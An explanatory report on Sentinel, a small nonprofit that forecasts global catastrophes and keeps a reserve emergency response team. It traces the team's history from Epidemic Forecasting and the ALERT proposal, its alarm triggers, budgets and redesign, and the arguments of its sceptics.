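# Sentinel's emergency response team and its plans for rapid response to catastrophes

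## What Sentinel is and where its response team came from

Sentinel is a small American nonprofit that watches the news for early signs of global catastrophes, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI disaster. The forecaster Nuño Sempere started the project in late 2023. Rai Sur, a software entrepreneur, had joined him as cofounder by August 2024.

Sentinel has two parts. Its foresight team, a handful of part-time forecasters, reads the news each week, puts probabilities on events that could escalate, and publishes the results in a newsletter. In September 2024, Sentinel's homepage listed the invasion of Ukraine, cyberattacks and North Korean missile tests as examples of events that might escalate. Its emergency response team is a reserve of people who have agreed to drop their other work when the forecasters raise the alarm. The newsletter has since become the better-known half of the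 work. It had 3,936 subscribers in November 2025, when Sur and Sempere (2025) appealed for funds in *Sentinel*. Sentinel's website described the response team as "somewhat inactive" in mid-2026. The team has a longer history, most of which predates the organisation.

### The forecasters

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of having people, rather than a statistical model, weigh the evidence about a future event and estimate its probability. Once the outcome is known, anyone can score the forecast. The usual measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors, so lower is better. On a yes-or-no question on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, a forecaster who gives 80% to an event that then occurs is off by 0.2 on both "yes" and "no", for a score of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. A 50% forecast scores 0.5, and total confidence in the wrong answer scores 2.

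Sentinel's forecasters came from Samotsvety Forecasting, a group that Sempere started with Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland. The three entered CSET-Foretell, a tournament on security and technology questions that was later renamed INFER. It ranked teams by how far their errors fell below the typical entrant's. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, they won in 2020 with a relative score of −0.912, compared with −0.062 for the runner-up, and won again in 2021 with −3.259, compared with −0.889.

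Three people earned that record, and only one of them, Sempere, joined Sentinel's foresight team. His colleagues there in 2024, Lisa Murillo, Vidur Kapur and Tolga Bilge, were also members of Samotsvety. On Good Judgment Open, where lower scores are better, Bilge has scored 0.164 against a median of 0.254, and Kapur 0.276 against 0.372. These are good scores, though less impressive than the tournament wins that Sentinel's supporters cite.

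### Epidemic Forecasting

The response team descends from Epidemic Forecasting, a project that Jan Kulveit improvised in early 2020 while doing AI alignment research at Oxford. Kulveit (2022) writes in *What we tried* that he expected epidemic modellers to let decision-makers down. He thought they would serve prestigious clients such as the American and British health authorities and leave most of the developing world without forecasts. He also expected them to use confirmed cases where they needed estimates of real infections, and to present results in forms that ministers couldn't use. He spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to act. Then he launched the project with colleagues and with friends from the Czech branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

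Skilled forecasters first estimated quantities that nobody could measure directly, such as the true number of infected people in a country. The group fed those estimates into an epidemic model and put the output on a public dashboard, where users could compare the possible effects of no restrictions, mild ones or strong ones. The group soon received more requests for help than it could handle, and it turned away the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people. It did advise several state-level governments in Pakistan and join a modelling consortium at Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. Its study of which government restrictions slowed the virus appeared in *Science*. Sempere and Kapur were among the contributors.

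Some of the group's work had little effect. It dropped its database of government restrictions after finding that another Oxford team had built a similar one. It also advised a vaccine manufacturer on where to run trials, since a trial finishes sooner where there are many infections. Kulveit thinks the advice made little difference because COVID was so widespread. He has been candid about such things, but he is describing a project he helped organise, and he gives no figure for lives saved.

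The failure most relevant to Sentinel was that the group could not get promised funding in time. In June 2020 it wanted to build a dashboard that would warn Western countries of new waves about three months ahead, and a large funder had agreed to pay. Oxford could not accept the money in a way that let the group hire forecasters soon enough. The group then tried to take the money through a charity, but the funder could not give to a charity it had not vetted, and vetting would have taken too long and cost too much for a $100,000 grant. *How we failed* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022) adds that no funder within effective altruism stepped in either.

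### The ALERT proposal

Gavin Leech, who founded the research consultancy Arb Research, worked with Kulveit to turn this experience into a plan. On 5 April 2022, their *Case for emergency response teams* proposed an Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, or ALERT. (Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal morally.) They wanted to have ready in advance what Epidemic Forecasting had needed to find in a hurry.

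Leech and Kulveit considered a full-time team but thought it probably unworkable, because the people they most wanted would have to give up too much to sit waiting. They proposed 30 to 50 reservists instead. Each would promise something like a better than 90% chance of being able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. The reservists might include lawyers, clinical trial leaders and people from the media, and might form teams of five to ten around fields such as biology, machine learning or international relations. They thought the obvious recruits were academics, consultants and the self-employed. They were especially hopeful about doctoral students, who can change projects at short notice if an adviser agrees and often need no extra funding to do so.

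A "dormant" institution would support the reservists. It would be a legal body, or several under American, European and other law, with up-to-date paperwork, money in its account and the power to hire. Such a body would have prevented the trouble Epidemic Forecasting had in June 2020. It would keep more managers on call than it seemed to need, because Epidemic Forecasting had run short of people who could both do research and run a project. A secretary would monitor risks around the world and call up the relevant team once a risk crossed a set threshold.

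The reservists would meet once a year for 7 to 14 days, either to play a wargame (a fictional crisis in which players make decisions) or to work on a minor real emergency. This idea also came from the experience of 2020, when Epidemic Forecasting functioned only because its core members already knew one another. Its organisers believed that training together beforehand would have settled differences over management and commitment.

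Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum liked the idea. One of them, Connor Flexman, who had worked on Epidemic Forecasting, advised starting much smaller, because a group that begins with 30 or more experts may make its early mistakes a lasting part of its culture. Leech replied that nothing was irreversible and that a new director would decide how to begin.

By 11 October 2022 the plan seemed close to working. Leech reported seed funding, a board with members from biosecurity and AI, and 50 candidate reservists. The search for a director was well advanced, with 30 interviews and trials done. BlueDot, a company that tracks disease outbreaks, and ALLFED, a charity that plans how to feed people after a global disaster, had offered to share their monitoring systems. But much still depended on hiring a director. When a volunteer wrote that he had signed up as a reservist and heard nothing, Leech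 apologised and said he was leaving confirmations to the new director.

ALERT never hired one, and the project lapsed. In June 2024 a commenter asked Leech whether it had failed by ignoring Flexman's advice. Leech said no, and that there had only ever been five people and a list of contacts. The main obstacle, he wrote, was "trying to solve executive search and funding at the same time", since strong candidates want to see money before they commit and funders want to see a strong candidate. He attributed the deadlock to perhaps not having enough influence himself. Joel Becker, who later gave money to Sempere's version, understood that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, set a very high bar for the leader of any such project, though he warned that he might be misremembering.

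### Sempere's relaunch

Sempere had read the proposal, and later events made him keener on it. In February 2022 he and Yagudin predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead, and they made roughly $19,000 betting on prediction markets. But they could not help enough people get out of Ukraine or Russia, or affect the outcome, he writes in a short history on Sentinel's website. He had also lost some confidence in long-range forecasts about AI. He expected AI to matter a great deal, but forecasting works poorly when nobody knows the right question to ask, and it works much better over weeks than over years. A threat that no one can describe today might still become visible a few weeks or months before it arrives.

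He took the idea to Manifund, a website where people propose charitable projects and donors back them in public. *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team* dates from the last eight weeks of 2023, since it links to an essay Sempere published on 7 November, and Becker, who pledged $5,000, was budgeting for grants to make before 31 December. Sempere called the project "a bet on variance", meaning that a general-purpose reserve does not depend on any one theory of where danger will come from, and that it compares better with the alternatives the more surprising the future turns out to be.

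The plan reversed ALERT's order of work. Sempere would start with the reservists who could join immediately, any workable way of calling them up, and one training exercise. Better alarms and pay for reservists could come later. He preferred no legal body at first. He wanted a few people to contribute $20,000 to $50,000 each and offered some of his own money from consulting. He considered the search for a large budget a distraction, because big funders are slow to trust. He also named himself as the person responsible, so the project did not need to find a director.

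Becker liked that last point because ALERT needed someone to take responsibility for it. But he had not thought about whether Sempere was the right leader, and he worried that the forecasters might raise an alarm and nobody would respond. Isaak Freeman, another early donor, matched Becker's gift. Leech also backed the relaunch, writing that Sempere had "some rare and essential qualities" and lacked some others. Sempere and Sur (2024), in *Sentinel Funding Memo*, put the total raised through Manifund by March 2024 at $10,000, half the smallest single contribution Sempere had hoped for.

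Sempere's other early assumption was too hopeful. He wrote in the proposal that gathering reservists was "done by previous projects, easy to pick up", but ALERT's organisers never handed over their list. Instead, they wrote to the people on it and directed them to a new sign-up form, and most never signed up. By March 2024 Sempere had about five reservists, whereas Leech had counted 50 candidates.

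Two collaborators, Quinn Dougherty and Nathaniel Cooke, disliked the word "longtermist" in the team's name, so ALERT became plain Alert. Kulveit then asked for a different name, and it became Sentinel. Cooke later left. He wanted the group to make decisions democratically, while Sempere preferred to delegate quickly.

### The team in 2024

By July 2024, a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk, had given Sentinel $85,000. Sentinel spent some of it on registering as a nonprofit. ALERT's founders had wanted a legal body from the outset, but the team was formed first. Forecasters had been easy to recruit. Sempere brought them in, ran the team for a few weeks and then left them to take turns leading it. They used software that scanned about two million news items a week. Recruiting responders took longer. Sur, who had cofounded a financial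 technology company and served as its chief technology officer, became head of emergency response.

Sempere looked for talented people without conventional jobs, whom Sentinel's *Emergency response team* page described as "capable strays". He reasoned that a programmer at Google has more money and prestige but, unlike them, can't walk out of the office for a month.

On 13 August 2024 Sempere and Sur listed ten members. Two were themselves. A third, the biosecurity consultant Alex Demarsh, was acting more as an adviser than as a reservist. That left seven:

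- Gavin Leech
- Vivian Belenky, a biosecurity researcher
- Nathan Young, a product manager who had worked on a handbook of technology for the pandemic
- Mathias Bonde, who had run a centre for aid policy
- Dušan Nešić, chief operating officer of the AI safety organisation PIBBSS
- Raymond Douglas, who directed a research residency
- Sapphire, a former cryptocurrency entrepreneur

It was a team of generalists with some depth in biology, and the list included no specialist in nuclear weapons or disaster response. The founders knew about the gaps. The smallest of the three annual budgets they proposed to donors, $345,800, included $50,000 for emergency response and recruiting 20 reservists to cover those and other fields.

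A commenter on Manifund's *Fund Sentinel for Q4 2024* asked what protocols the team had for responding quickly and whether there were operational documents to read. Sur answered that there were none yet. The team had the forecasters' weekly minutes and a Slack workspace for raising an alarm and coordinating.

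## What would set the team in motion and what it would do

Sentinel's forecasters decide when to alert the response team. Sentinel wrote on its 2024 homepage that they do so "when they deem the risk high enough". Its public descriptions of the team don't give a numerical threshold.

### From a news item to an alarm

The process starts with a program Sempere wrote, which searches the news for keywords and passes the results to a language model. If the model rates an item as urgent enough, the program emails the forecasters, according to Sentinel's history of the project. The forecasters estimate how likely the event is to grow into a global catastrophe. If they think the risk is high enough, they alert the response team and then the public. After that, they work with the response team on what could happen next and how likely each scenario is.

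Sentinel's examples of events that might escalate included the war in Ukraine, cyberattacks, North Korean missile tests and a joke by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "AGI has been achieved internally". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.) Events like these can hardly trigger a response on their own, since North Korea tests missiles in most years, but they give the forecasters reason to look more closely.

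"High enough" also doesn't specify whose estimate counts. The main figure in Sentinel's newsletter is the geometric mean of the forecasters' estimates, a kind of average that a single high estimate raises less than it would an ordinary mean. The newsletter also gives the lowest and highest estimates in brackets, and the range can be very wide. In late June 2026, Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026) put the chance that Ukraine would control all of Crimea by the end of the year at 14%, with individual estimates from 3% to 75%. If the threshold for some danger were 20%, a similar set of estimates would have a mean below the threshold and at least one estimate far above it. This matters for a team that hopes to catch surprises, because the first forecaster to notice one may be the only one who sees it at that point.

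The best argument for leaving the trigger to judgement is that nobody can set a threshold for a danger that hasn't been described. Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that various dangers would directly kill more than a million people in a single year during the next decade. War came first at 23%, followed by a natural pandemic at 22%. "The unexpected", meaning anything not on the list, came third at 21%, well ahead of AI at 10%. Only four people answered the question about the unexpected, with estimates from 15% to 30%. Sempere, who wrote up the results, noted that Sentinel had so far focused particularly on the unexpected. The drawback of relying on judgement is that reservists and donors can't check afterwards whether the forecasters should have raised the alarm and didn't.

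### The coloured marks in the newsletter

Each weekly brief has a coloured mark in its title that looks like an alert level. Sentinel's 2024 homepage similarly put "Risk: Low" beside each recent update. The label stayed at "Low" when the World Health Organization declared mpox an international emergency and when the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh was assassinated in Iran.

In August 2025 Sempere explained that green meant Sentinel saw no signals of a global catastrophe in the short term. The meaning of yellow is less clear. Sentinel's *Israel attacks Iran, US protests continue* (2025) had a yellow mark, and so did the brief that Sempere (2026) published in April 2026, after the United States seized an Iranian cargo ship. By late June 2026 the mark was green again, although the US and Iran had just exchanged strikes and the death toll from Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had risen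 from 256 to 360 in a week.

One reader asked whether there was a legend for the colours, and another asked whether a yellow mark reflected the conflict with Iran. Sentinel said that it did, and added, "Currently codes a bit undefined". Sentinel has not publicly tied any colour to a call-up of the team. The yellow brief of June 2025 linked to a dashboard made by Nathan Young, one of the reservists, but did not mention activating the team. A reader can take yellow to mean little more than that the forecasters are more worried than usual.

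### ALERT's rule

ALERT's founders, Leech and Kulveit, had wanted a firmer trigger, with a risk threshold that was clearly specified and relatively low. But they also wrote that "the bar should be high for activating ALERT", and they didn't explain how that was consistent with a low threshold.

One way to reconcile them is to require high stakes but only a low probability. A small chance of nuclear war would then qualify, but a local flood would not, even if it were certain. Their examples mostly fit this reading. They thought COVID and a massive geomagnetic storm were good cases for the team. They ruled out humanitarian crises after regional disasters, because many organisations already specialise in those and the reservists would bring no special skill. They were unsure about a diplomatic proposal to loosen a nuclear treaty and about a crash programme to develop a vaccine, where most of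 the work is regulation, manufacturing and logistics. Leech made the threshold less clear in October 2022, when he told a commenter that ALERT would also activate for lesser dangers, partly because a crisis is a chance to learn things that are hard to learn at other times.

Leech also gave some sample triggers that year, which he called "unvetted":

- COVID in late December 2019
- a nuclear explosion of any kind
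- a new leak on the scale of Edward Snowden's
- an apparent discovery of new physics
- an attempt at climate engineering
- a worldwide drop in wind speeds
- a volcano behaving oddly

Most of these triggers are events anyone can observe, so the team would not need to agree on a probability before acting. But they can come too late or too often. By the time a nuclear weapon has exploded, the best moment to act may have passed. Unusual volcanic activity is almost always harmless on a global scale. Samotsvety estimated about a 1% chance that, at some point in the next decade, a volcano would kill more than a million people within one year.

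In Leech's other example, Russia and Ukraine, ALERT would have responded in stages, beginning a minor investigation in December 2021 and expanding it to active forecasting of nuclear risk by the end of January. Working in stages makes a low threshold much more practical, because the first step takes only a few people's time. ALERT would also have had a director who listened to the forecasters and decided each day whether to call up the reservists, usually in about an hour. Sentinel's forecasters raise the alarm, but it is unclear from its public descriptions who then decides that the reservists should drop their work.

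### The price of a low threshold

A team with a low threshold for starting work would respond mostly to false alarms, as an example with invented numbers (not Sentinel's) shows. Suppose the forecasts are accurate and the team starts work whenever the chance of a catastrophe reaches 5%. About 19 call-ups in 20 will then be false alarms. If nine reservists work for two weeks each time, they will spend 360 person-weeks, or about seven years of one person's work, for each real catastrophe. With a threshold of 50%, only half the call-ups will be false alarms, and the total will fall to 36 person-weeks. But the team will start late, or not at all, if the catastrophe looks unlikely until the last few days.

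Seven years of work is well worth it if the team can do much about a disaster that might kill millions. The harder problem is getting people to keep answering, since a reservist who has cancelled two weeks of work for nothing on four occasions may ignore the fifth call. Commenting on the ALERT proposal, Julia Wise described having recently tried to run something similar on the risk of nuclear war, and having been afraid both of wasting people's time and of asking for too little of it if the danger turned out to be extremely important.

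In his late-2023 proposal on Manifund's *ALERT* page, Sempere wanted later versions of the alarm to catch more emergencies in time and produce fewer false positives. Joel Becker, the donor, thought this might be hard and suggested that the "and" should at least be "and/or". His concern was reasonable, because with any given set of forecasts, moving the alarm's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Sentinel would need better forecasts to reduce both, and most of its money has gone into forecasting.

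### The reservists between emergencies

Above all, Sentinel asked that its "capable strays" be independent and able to switch quickly to something new. It also hoped for people who could travel abroad at short notice, manage others, speak other languages or reach contacts in countries where a crisis might break out, but did not require any of these.

In calm times, reservists' duties are to take part in occasional exercises, either wargames or trial runs on a small real emergency, and to keep enough slack to leave their other work. That includes telling other projects in advance that an emergency will take precedence. Sempere had also wanted reservists available in every time zone, and enough money that they would not have to bear the whole cost of dropping their work. The terms for reservists are looser than ALERT's, which included two days' notice and a week or two of training together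 each year.

In 2024 Sempere and Sur drew up a longer list of work for quiet periods. The team would practise on real events that fell short of catastrophe and develop training in high-stakes decisions. It would keep a catalogue of "live players", their term for people and organisations able and willing to act in new ways during a crisis, and work out who could introduce the team to each of them. It would also prepare for jobs that come up in almost any emergency, such as putting up a website or collecting donations and passing them on. Their smallest proposed budget included reports on three real interventions. The middle budget of $544,700 added ten reservists and a product such as a searchable map of live players and their motives.

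### What the team would do in an emergency

Sempere and Sur described two ways the team could act. Where an organisation with the right resources or expertise already exists, the team tries to get it to act sooner. It works out which people there could help, writes messages that might persuade them, and sends them through public and private channels. Where no such organisation exists, or none is willing to act, the team does as much of the work as it can until someone more capable and motivated comes along. They thought this second role was more important.

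The roles require different strengths. The team needs contacts and a reputation to get a ministry or a large charity to act, and the newsletter could give it both. To do the work itself, it needs skills, money and practice. It also has to judge honestly when someone else has become better at the job, which is hard for a group in the middle of a crisis it was the first to notice.

Sentinel's own examples are brief. In the first, Sempere and Yagudin had two weeks' warning of the invasion of Ukraine, and a response team could have used that time to get people onto planes out of the country before the government introduced the draft. This is what Sentinel means by permissionless action, since nobody needs official approval to buy someone a plane ticket. But the passengers would have had to leave their homes based on a forecast.

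Another example is a sudden rise in the likelihood of a third world war. The team might begin by stockpiling supplies, but Sentinel does not say for whom, and nine people could not stockpile enough for many others.

The last example depends on ALLFED, the disaster-food charity. If a nuclear war or a huge eruption filled the upper atmosphere with soot or ash, far less sunlight would reach the ground and harvests would fail. ALLFED has preliminary plans for turning wood into edible food, and Sentinel's team could help carry them out. The reservists own no factories, so they would presumably help by persuading governments and companies to begin. By mid-2026 Sentinel listed David Denkenberger, who cofounded ALLFED, as a member of the response team.

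ALERT would have stayed closer to desk work than Sentinel's team. Leech told a commenter that it planned no humanitarian work and would not be "moving much physical plant around", and he recommended ALLFED and others for that. He expected the reservists to do the kind of research and advisory work that Epidemic Forecasting had done during COVID. He thought conflicts between great powers were unusually hard for outsiders to influence with research and data. At most, ALERT might turn forecasts of war into plain advice to individuals about whether to go or stay. Sentinel's Ukrainian example includes both that kind of advice and a plane ticket.

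### A worked scenario: mass persuasion by AI

The founders' most detailed account of a response concerns the first large-scale use of highly persuasive AI. They admitted that the exercise is flawed because any scenario they can describe is easier to foresee than the surprises they worry about most. They imagined someone using such a system to trigger a needless city evacuation as a distraction, to steer elections or protests through companion chatbots, or to weaken trust within NATO. They also recalled that rumours of an official quarantine of Manhattan spread in March and April 2020 without the help of such AI.

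When the forecasters notice that AI systems are quickly becoming more persuasive, or that someone is using them in suspicious ways, they alert the response team. Its AI specialists then decide whether they can build a detector that tells machine-made persuasion from ordinary human writing. If they can, the team pays engineers to train one and offers it to everyone through a website and an API.

The forecasters may also spot small trial runs before the main campaign. If they do, the team tries to find out who is behind them by locating the servers and comparing the messages with the output of well-known models to see which one produced them. It then looks at the language, subject and channels of the messages for clues to the eventual target.

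If the campaign goes ahead anyway, the team contacts people who have received the messages and collects the arguments. The founders hoped that certain facts, or certain prompts typed back to the machine, might make the persuasion fail.

Each step is worth trying, and the scenario helps show what a small private team might do in its first days. But the steps depend on skills that the 2024 team mostly lacked. Sur had worked on AI software at Microsoft, but none of the seven reservists who were neither founders nor advisers had a listed background in building detectors or tracing servers. A competent attacker would also hide the servers, and a detector would have to keep up with every new model. Raising the alarm would again depend on judgement, because the founders did not say how persuasive a system would have to be, or how suspicious its use, before the reservists dropped their work.

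### The 2025 redesign

By November 2025 the founders, Sur and Sempere, considered their way of organising the team "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable", though they still liked the idea of people agreeing beforehand to help in an emergency. They proposed replacing that arrangement with four projects costing $425,000 in total, about a quarter of the $1.6 million they wanted for the whole organisation. They had no money for any of the four at the time.

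The first was an alert system, which would cost $130,000 to develop and run for a year. Anyone could sign up for warnings by text message, phone call, email, Signal or WhatsApp, and other organisations could connect their own software to it. When volunteers signed up, an AI system would ask what they could do. The founders would no longer have to recruit every reservist themselves, and in a crisis they could search for people with the right skills, resources or connections. The newsletter's readership had grown sevenfold in a year, so they had many more potential volunteers.

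In an open system, volunteers and outside subscribers might get the same alert at the same time, whereas under the 2024 plan a small team heard before the public. People could choose which kinds of alert they received, which might make false alarms easier to tolerate. But the founders would know much less about their volunteers. The proposal also set no threshold for a response, which would still begin when the forecasters saw news that raised their estimate of the chance of a large catastrophe.

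The founders also wanted to hire a head of emergency response at $150,000 a year. They believed that people differ greatly in how well they solve problems in a crisis, and that an exceptional organiser would be worth a high salary. This person would write the operational documents that the team had lacked in 2024, including protocols and playbooks for different emergencies. They would also run the exercises, find partner organisations and negotiate agreements with them in advance.

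A further $100,000 would go into a fund that Sentinel could spend within 24 hours. The grant that Epidemic Forecasting could not get in time in June 2020 was for the same amount. The founders worried most about dangers that seem too speculative to other donors, but whose possible harm is so large that even a modest probability justifies spending. They planned to hold the money in several currencies and in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money), because even a bank transfer might take too long. The fund could pay for travel, protective equipment, translators or the genetic sequencing of a new pathogen.

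The remaining $45,000 would pay for three drills on smaller problems, at $15,000 each, including payments to participants. The drills would test the alert system, measure how fast the group made decisions, and give volunteers practice in receiving and carrying out tasks. The founders expected them to expose ordinary failures of communication and organisation while these were still easy to fix. Drills would matter more under the new design than under the old one because people who sign up through a form do not already know one another, whereas the core members of Epidemic Forecasting did.

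## Why Sentinel thinks rapid response is neglected, and what sceptics reply

The founders' first argument for a response team is that people know little about dangers that are years away. Most projects to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) rest on a theory of how the catastrophe would happen. Sempere and Sur argued in 2024 that many years may pass before anyone learns whether such a theory is right. Their example was mechanistic interpretability, which studies how AI models compute their answers. Researchers in that field can point to progress now, but they may later find they were working on the wrong danger.

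Past long-range forecasts give little reason for confidence. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked at old forecasts with a range of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to score. The accuracy of long-range forecasts is therefore unknown, rather than shown to be poor. Research on climate adaptation, summarised by the American Economic Association, supports the founders more directly. It suggests that local policymakers may sometimes gain more from better short-term predictions than from longer-range models.

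But a short-range forecast only helps people who can act in the time it gives them. A city can cancel a festival in three weeks, but it can't build a vaccine factory. Someone has to pay for the factory years ahead, which means trusting a long-range model. Sur and Sempere don't deny this. They want a large enough share of humanity's "portfolio" of approaches to work quickly and assume little about the future.

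ALERT's founders, Leech and Kulveit, had also argued that the best chance to influence a critical moment may come while it is happening. People can then see the likely effects of their actions more clearly, more money and effort go into the problem, and powerful people are making real decisions. Crises also make once-unthinkable policies possible, and some of these last for decades. Airline passengers, for example, still took off their shoes at security long after the scare that started the practice.

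The same conditions can make a small group matter less, since it has to compete for attention with everyone else who has noticed the problem. Its best opportunity is probably the short period when forecasters can see the danger and most other people can't. Sempere and Sur wrote that acting even a day sooner is worth a lot when the possible loss is extremely high. Suppose infections in an epidemic double every four days and some measure would stop the growth. If a government adopts the measure eight days earlier, it avoids two doublings, and only a quarter as many people will have caught the disease by the time growth stops. The gain is smaller if the danger grows slowly, and there is no gain if nobody has a measure that works.

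The founders doubt that governments will use those days themselves. They think officials plan within the limits of what is politically acceptable in calm times, and that these limits widen too slowly once a crisis begins. They also see too little evidence that institutions that handle small crises badly will handle large ones better.

Sur and Sempere conclude that donors give too little to work that deals with uncertainty as it unfolds, but they don't estimate how much donors give now or how much would be enough. Other groups also work on rapid response. The researcher Haydn Belfield, commenting on the ALERT proposal, listed several similar efforts, including ALLFED's own rapid response work and informal networks that had formed quickly to advise on new AI rules. Joel Becker was building Dendritic, a project to combine monitoring and emergency response for biological threats. Governments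 also employ many emergency professionals, though Sempere and Sur think they may give more attention to familiar disasters such as earthquakes and be too sceptical of speculative ones. Sentinel is unusual mainly because it covers any kind of danger, including those nobody has thought of yet. This is a reason to fund it only if a small private team can achieve something.

### Can small private groups outdo institutions?

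The founders' favourite precedent is VaccinateCA, a volunteer project from when COVID vaccines first reached California and people could not easily find out which pharmacies had doses. The volunteers, mostly from the technology industry, phoned pharmacies to ask and collected what county health departments posted on social media. According to Sempere and Sur, the volunteers had a more complete and accurate record than the official channels within days, on a fraction of the budget of the state's My Turn system. They later covered the whole country and worked with companies such as Google.

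Sur and Sempere think the project worked because it told the public where to find doses, which had been nobody's job. Pharmacies were throwing away unused doses at the end of the day, even though everyone knew how valuable they were. The volunteers didn't need official permission to make phone calls.

In 2024 the founders wrote that VaccinateCA had saved thousands of lives, but they showed no calculation. The effect is hard to measure because vaccine was scarce. If the project helped someone find a dose that a pharmacy would otherwise have given to another person the next morning, the number of people vaccinated stayed the same. The project saved lives when it kept doses from being thrown away or got them sooner to people at high risk, and an estimate would have to count those cases. There is much better evidence that the volunteers were fast than for how many lives they saved. They also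 fixed only one step in the process, since others had invented, made and delivered the vaccine.

World Central Kitchen, the relief charity of the chef José Andrés, is a weaker precedent. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, Andrés took the first commercial flight to San Juan and started cooking in a friend's restaurant. Chefs, food trucks and volunteers joined him, and they served nearly 4 million meals. Sempere and Sur took this account from the charity's own marketing, and we can't tell from a count of meals how many people would otherwise have gone hungry. Andrés and his team were also professionals doing their usual work in harder conditions, whereas Sentinel recruits generalists to deal with unfamiliar threats. ALERT's founders had excluded this kind of relief work from their plan.

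#### The Lübeck vaccine

The founders' other precedent is much more contentious. Sempere's *Case study: The Lübeck vaccine* (2024) is about Winfried Stöcker, a German doctor who had sold his medical company for $1.3 billion. In March 2020 Stöcker developed a COVID vaccine in his private laboratory and tested it first on himself, then on relatives and employees. In September, after five immunisations in his family, he asked the head of the Paul Ehrlich Institute, Germany's vaccine regulator, to approve a study. He said he could have immunised the whole country within six months. By his account, the regulator had him prosecuted instead, though the authorities closed that case.

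He carried on, and by November 2021 he had given the vaccine to 20,000 people, according to *Investigation launched after German doctor administers 20,000 home-made Covid 'vaccines'* (Kirschbaum, 2021). That month the police stopped a vaccination drive at Lübeck airport, which he owned.

Sempere thought Stöcker had probably been right, though he admitted he didn't understand many of the technical details and that sources on Stöcker's side were easier to find. The vaccine worked in the same way as existing ones, such as those against hepatitis, so he expected the risk to be very low. He argued that nobody in a falling plane should demand a randomised trial before putting on a parachute. He concluded from the story that states are important but fallible, and that people can bypass them.

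Several readers defended the regulator. huw pointed out that established developers were already beginning human trials in March 2020, so a government willing to take more risks could have sped those up. Sempere called this a good point. David T rejected the comparison with a parachute, because even a harmless vaccine can lead to deaths if it doesn't work and people who believe they are immune stop being careful. A badly prepared vaccine can be much worse. Many years earlier, also in Lübeck, a contaminated batch of the normally safe tuberculosis vaccine had killed more than a quarter of the babies who received it.

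Neither of them had shown that Stöcker's vaccine was bad. David T had read in a critical but credible source that it was plausibly effective and similar in approach to the approved Novavax vaccine. A third reader, Larks, objected to using the police against people who wanted to take Stöcker's vaccine. Sempere replied that a more capable state could learn to tell an expert like Stöcker from a crank, and would not have to ban both.

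The dates weaken Sempere's argument. Haste made most sense in 2020, when the public had no vaccine. The airport drive took place eleven months after the European Union approved its first COVID vaccine, so the people in the queue had safer choices. Stöcker's request in September 2020 is a better test of whether the regulator was too slow, but five immunisations in one family can't show that a vaccine prevents disease. The 100,000 vaccinations he later claimed can't show this either without a comparison group.

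The courts have not settled the legal question either. Particle.news' *Lübeck Court Acquits Stöcker in Case Over Unauthorized 2021 COVID Vaccinations* reports that a regional court threw out Stöcker's 2024 conviction and €250,000 fine. The judges reasoned that giving doctors filled syringes for immediate use did not amount to unlawfully putting a medicine on the market. On 7 October 2026 a higher court overturned the acquittal and ordered a new hearing, without deciding whether he was guilty, according to airliners.de's *OLG hebt Freispruch für Winfried Stöcker nach Impfaktion am Lübecker Flughafen auf* (2026). Few reservists could endure five years of litigation. Most of what Sentinel has proposed, such as public websites and data gathering, carries far less legal risk.

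#### What the precedents leave out

Sempere and Sur chose these cases as inspirations, so the cases can't show how often small groups succeed. To find that out, someone would have to count all the private projects that tried to help in the same crises, including those that duplicated existing work, as Epidemic Forecasting's database of restrictions did.

VaccinateCA's volunteers, Andrés and Stöcker were also responding to emergencies that were already front-page news, not to forecasts. Their work is some evidence that private citizens can be useful in a crisis everyone recognises. Sentinel wants its reservists to act on a warning that most people don't yet believe, which is harder.

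### Should forecasters also respond?

Some early sceptics advised the founders to concentrate on foresight and leave the response to others. The forecasters had a strong record, while the response team had almost none. In a comment on the ALERT proposal, Kulveit wrote that "doing" often needs different people from forecasting and that some of the relevant skills may even be "anticorrelated", so that people better at one tend to be worse at the other. This seems plausible, since a forecaster has to keep several possibilities open and someone running an emergency has to commit to a plan. But Kulveit was explaining why ALERT should concentrate on doing, not arguing against a response team. If he is right, Sentinel needs different people for the two jobs, but they can still work in one organisation.

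In *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (2022), Linch Zhang, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, described a way to connect forecasting with crisis response. The centre would have 50 to 1,000 people, be modelled loosely on a hedge fund, and make private forecasts for decision-makers in effective altruism. "Cold teams" would review every question every 3 to 12 months. "Signal teams" would watch the news and other data for changes, and "hot teams" would revise the forecasts within a day. When the chance of a catastrophe passed a preset threshold, the centre would alert a trusted funder or a crisis response unit.

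Zhang was more specific than Sentinel about what the forecasters should predict. Zhang tentatively defined an existentially threatening pandemic as a disease with no known cure that kills everyone it infects, has infected more than 1,000 people, and spreads from each patient to more than four others on average in a population without immunity. Forecasters would estimate the chance of such a disease in the next month or year, so the centre could raise the alarm well before the thousandth infection.

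Zhang proposed the crisis unit as an optional addition because earlier warnings had led to so little action. Some effective altruists recognised early that COVID was serious and bought food and masks, but few did much to limit the outbreak. Some also foresaw the invasion of Ukraine, but nobody made plans to evacuate members of the movement there until the war had started. In Zhang's design, most of the unit's members would work very part-time until an emergency, much like Sentinel's reservists.

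One reader asked what useful actions the extra time would allow, and how much they would be worth. For an extremely deadly pandemic, the post had suggested that biosecurity specialists would drop their other work, some people would isolate themselves, and others would warn friends in government. Another reader, who liked the post, agreed that it relied entirely on one hypothetical use. Having a response unit leaves the first reader's question open, because the unit's members also need something effective to do.

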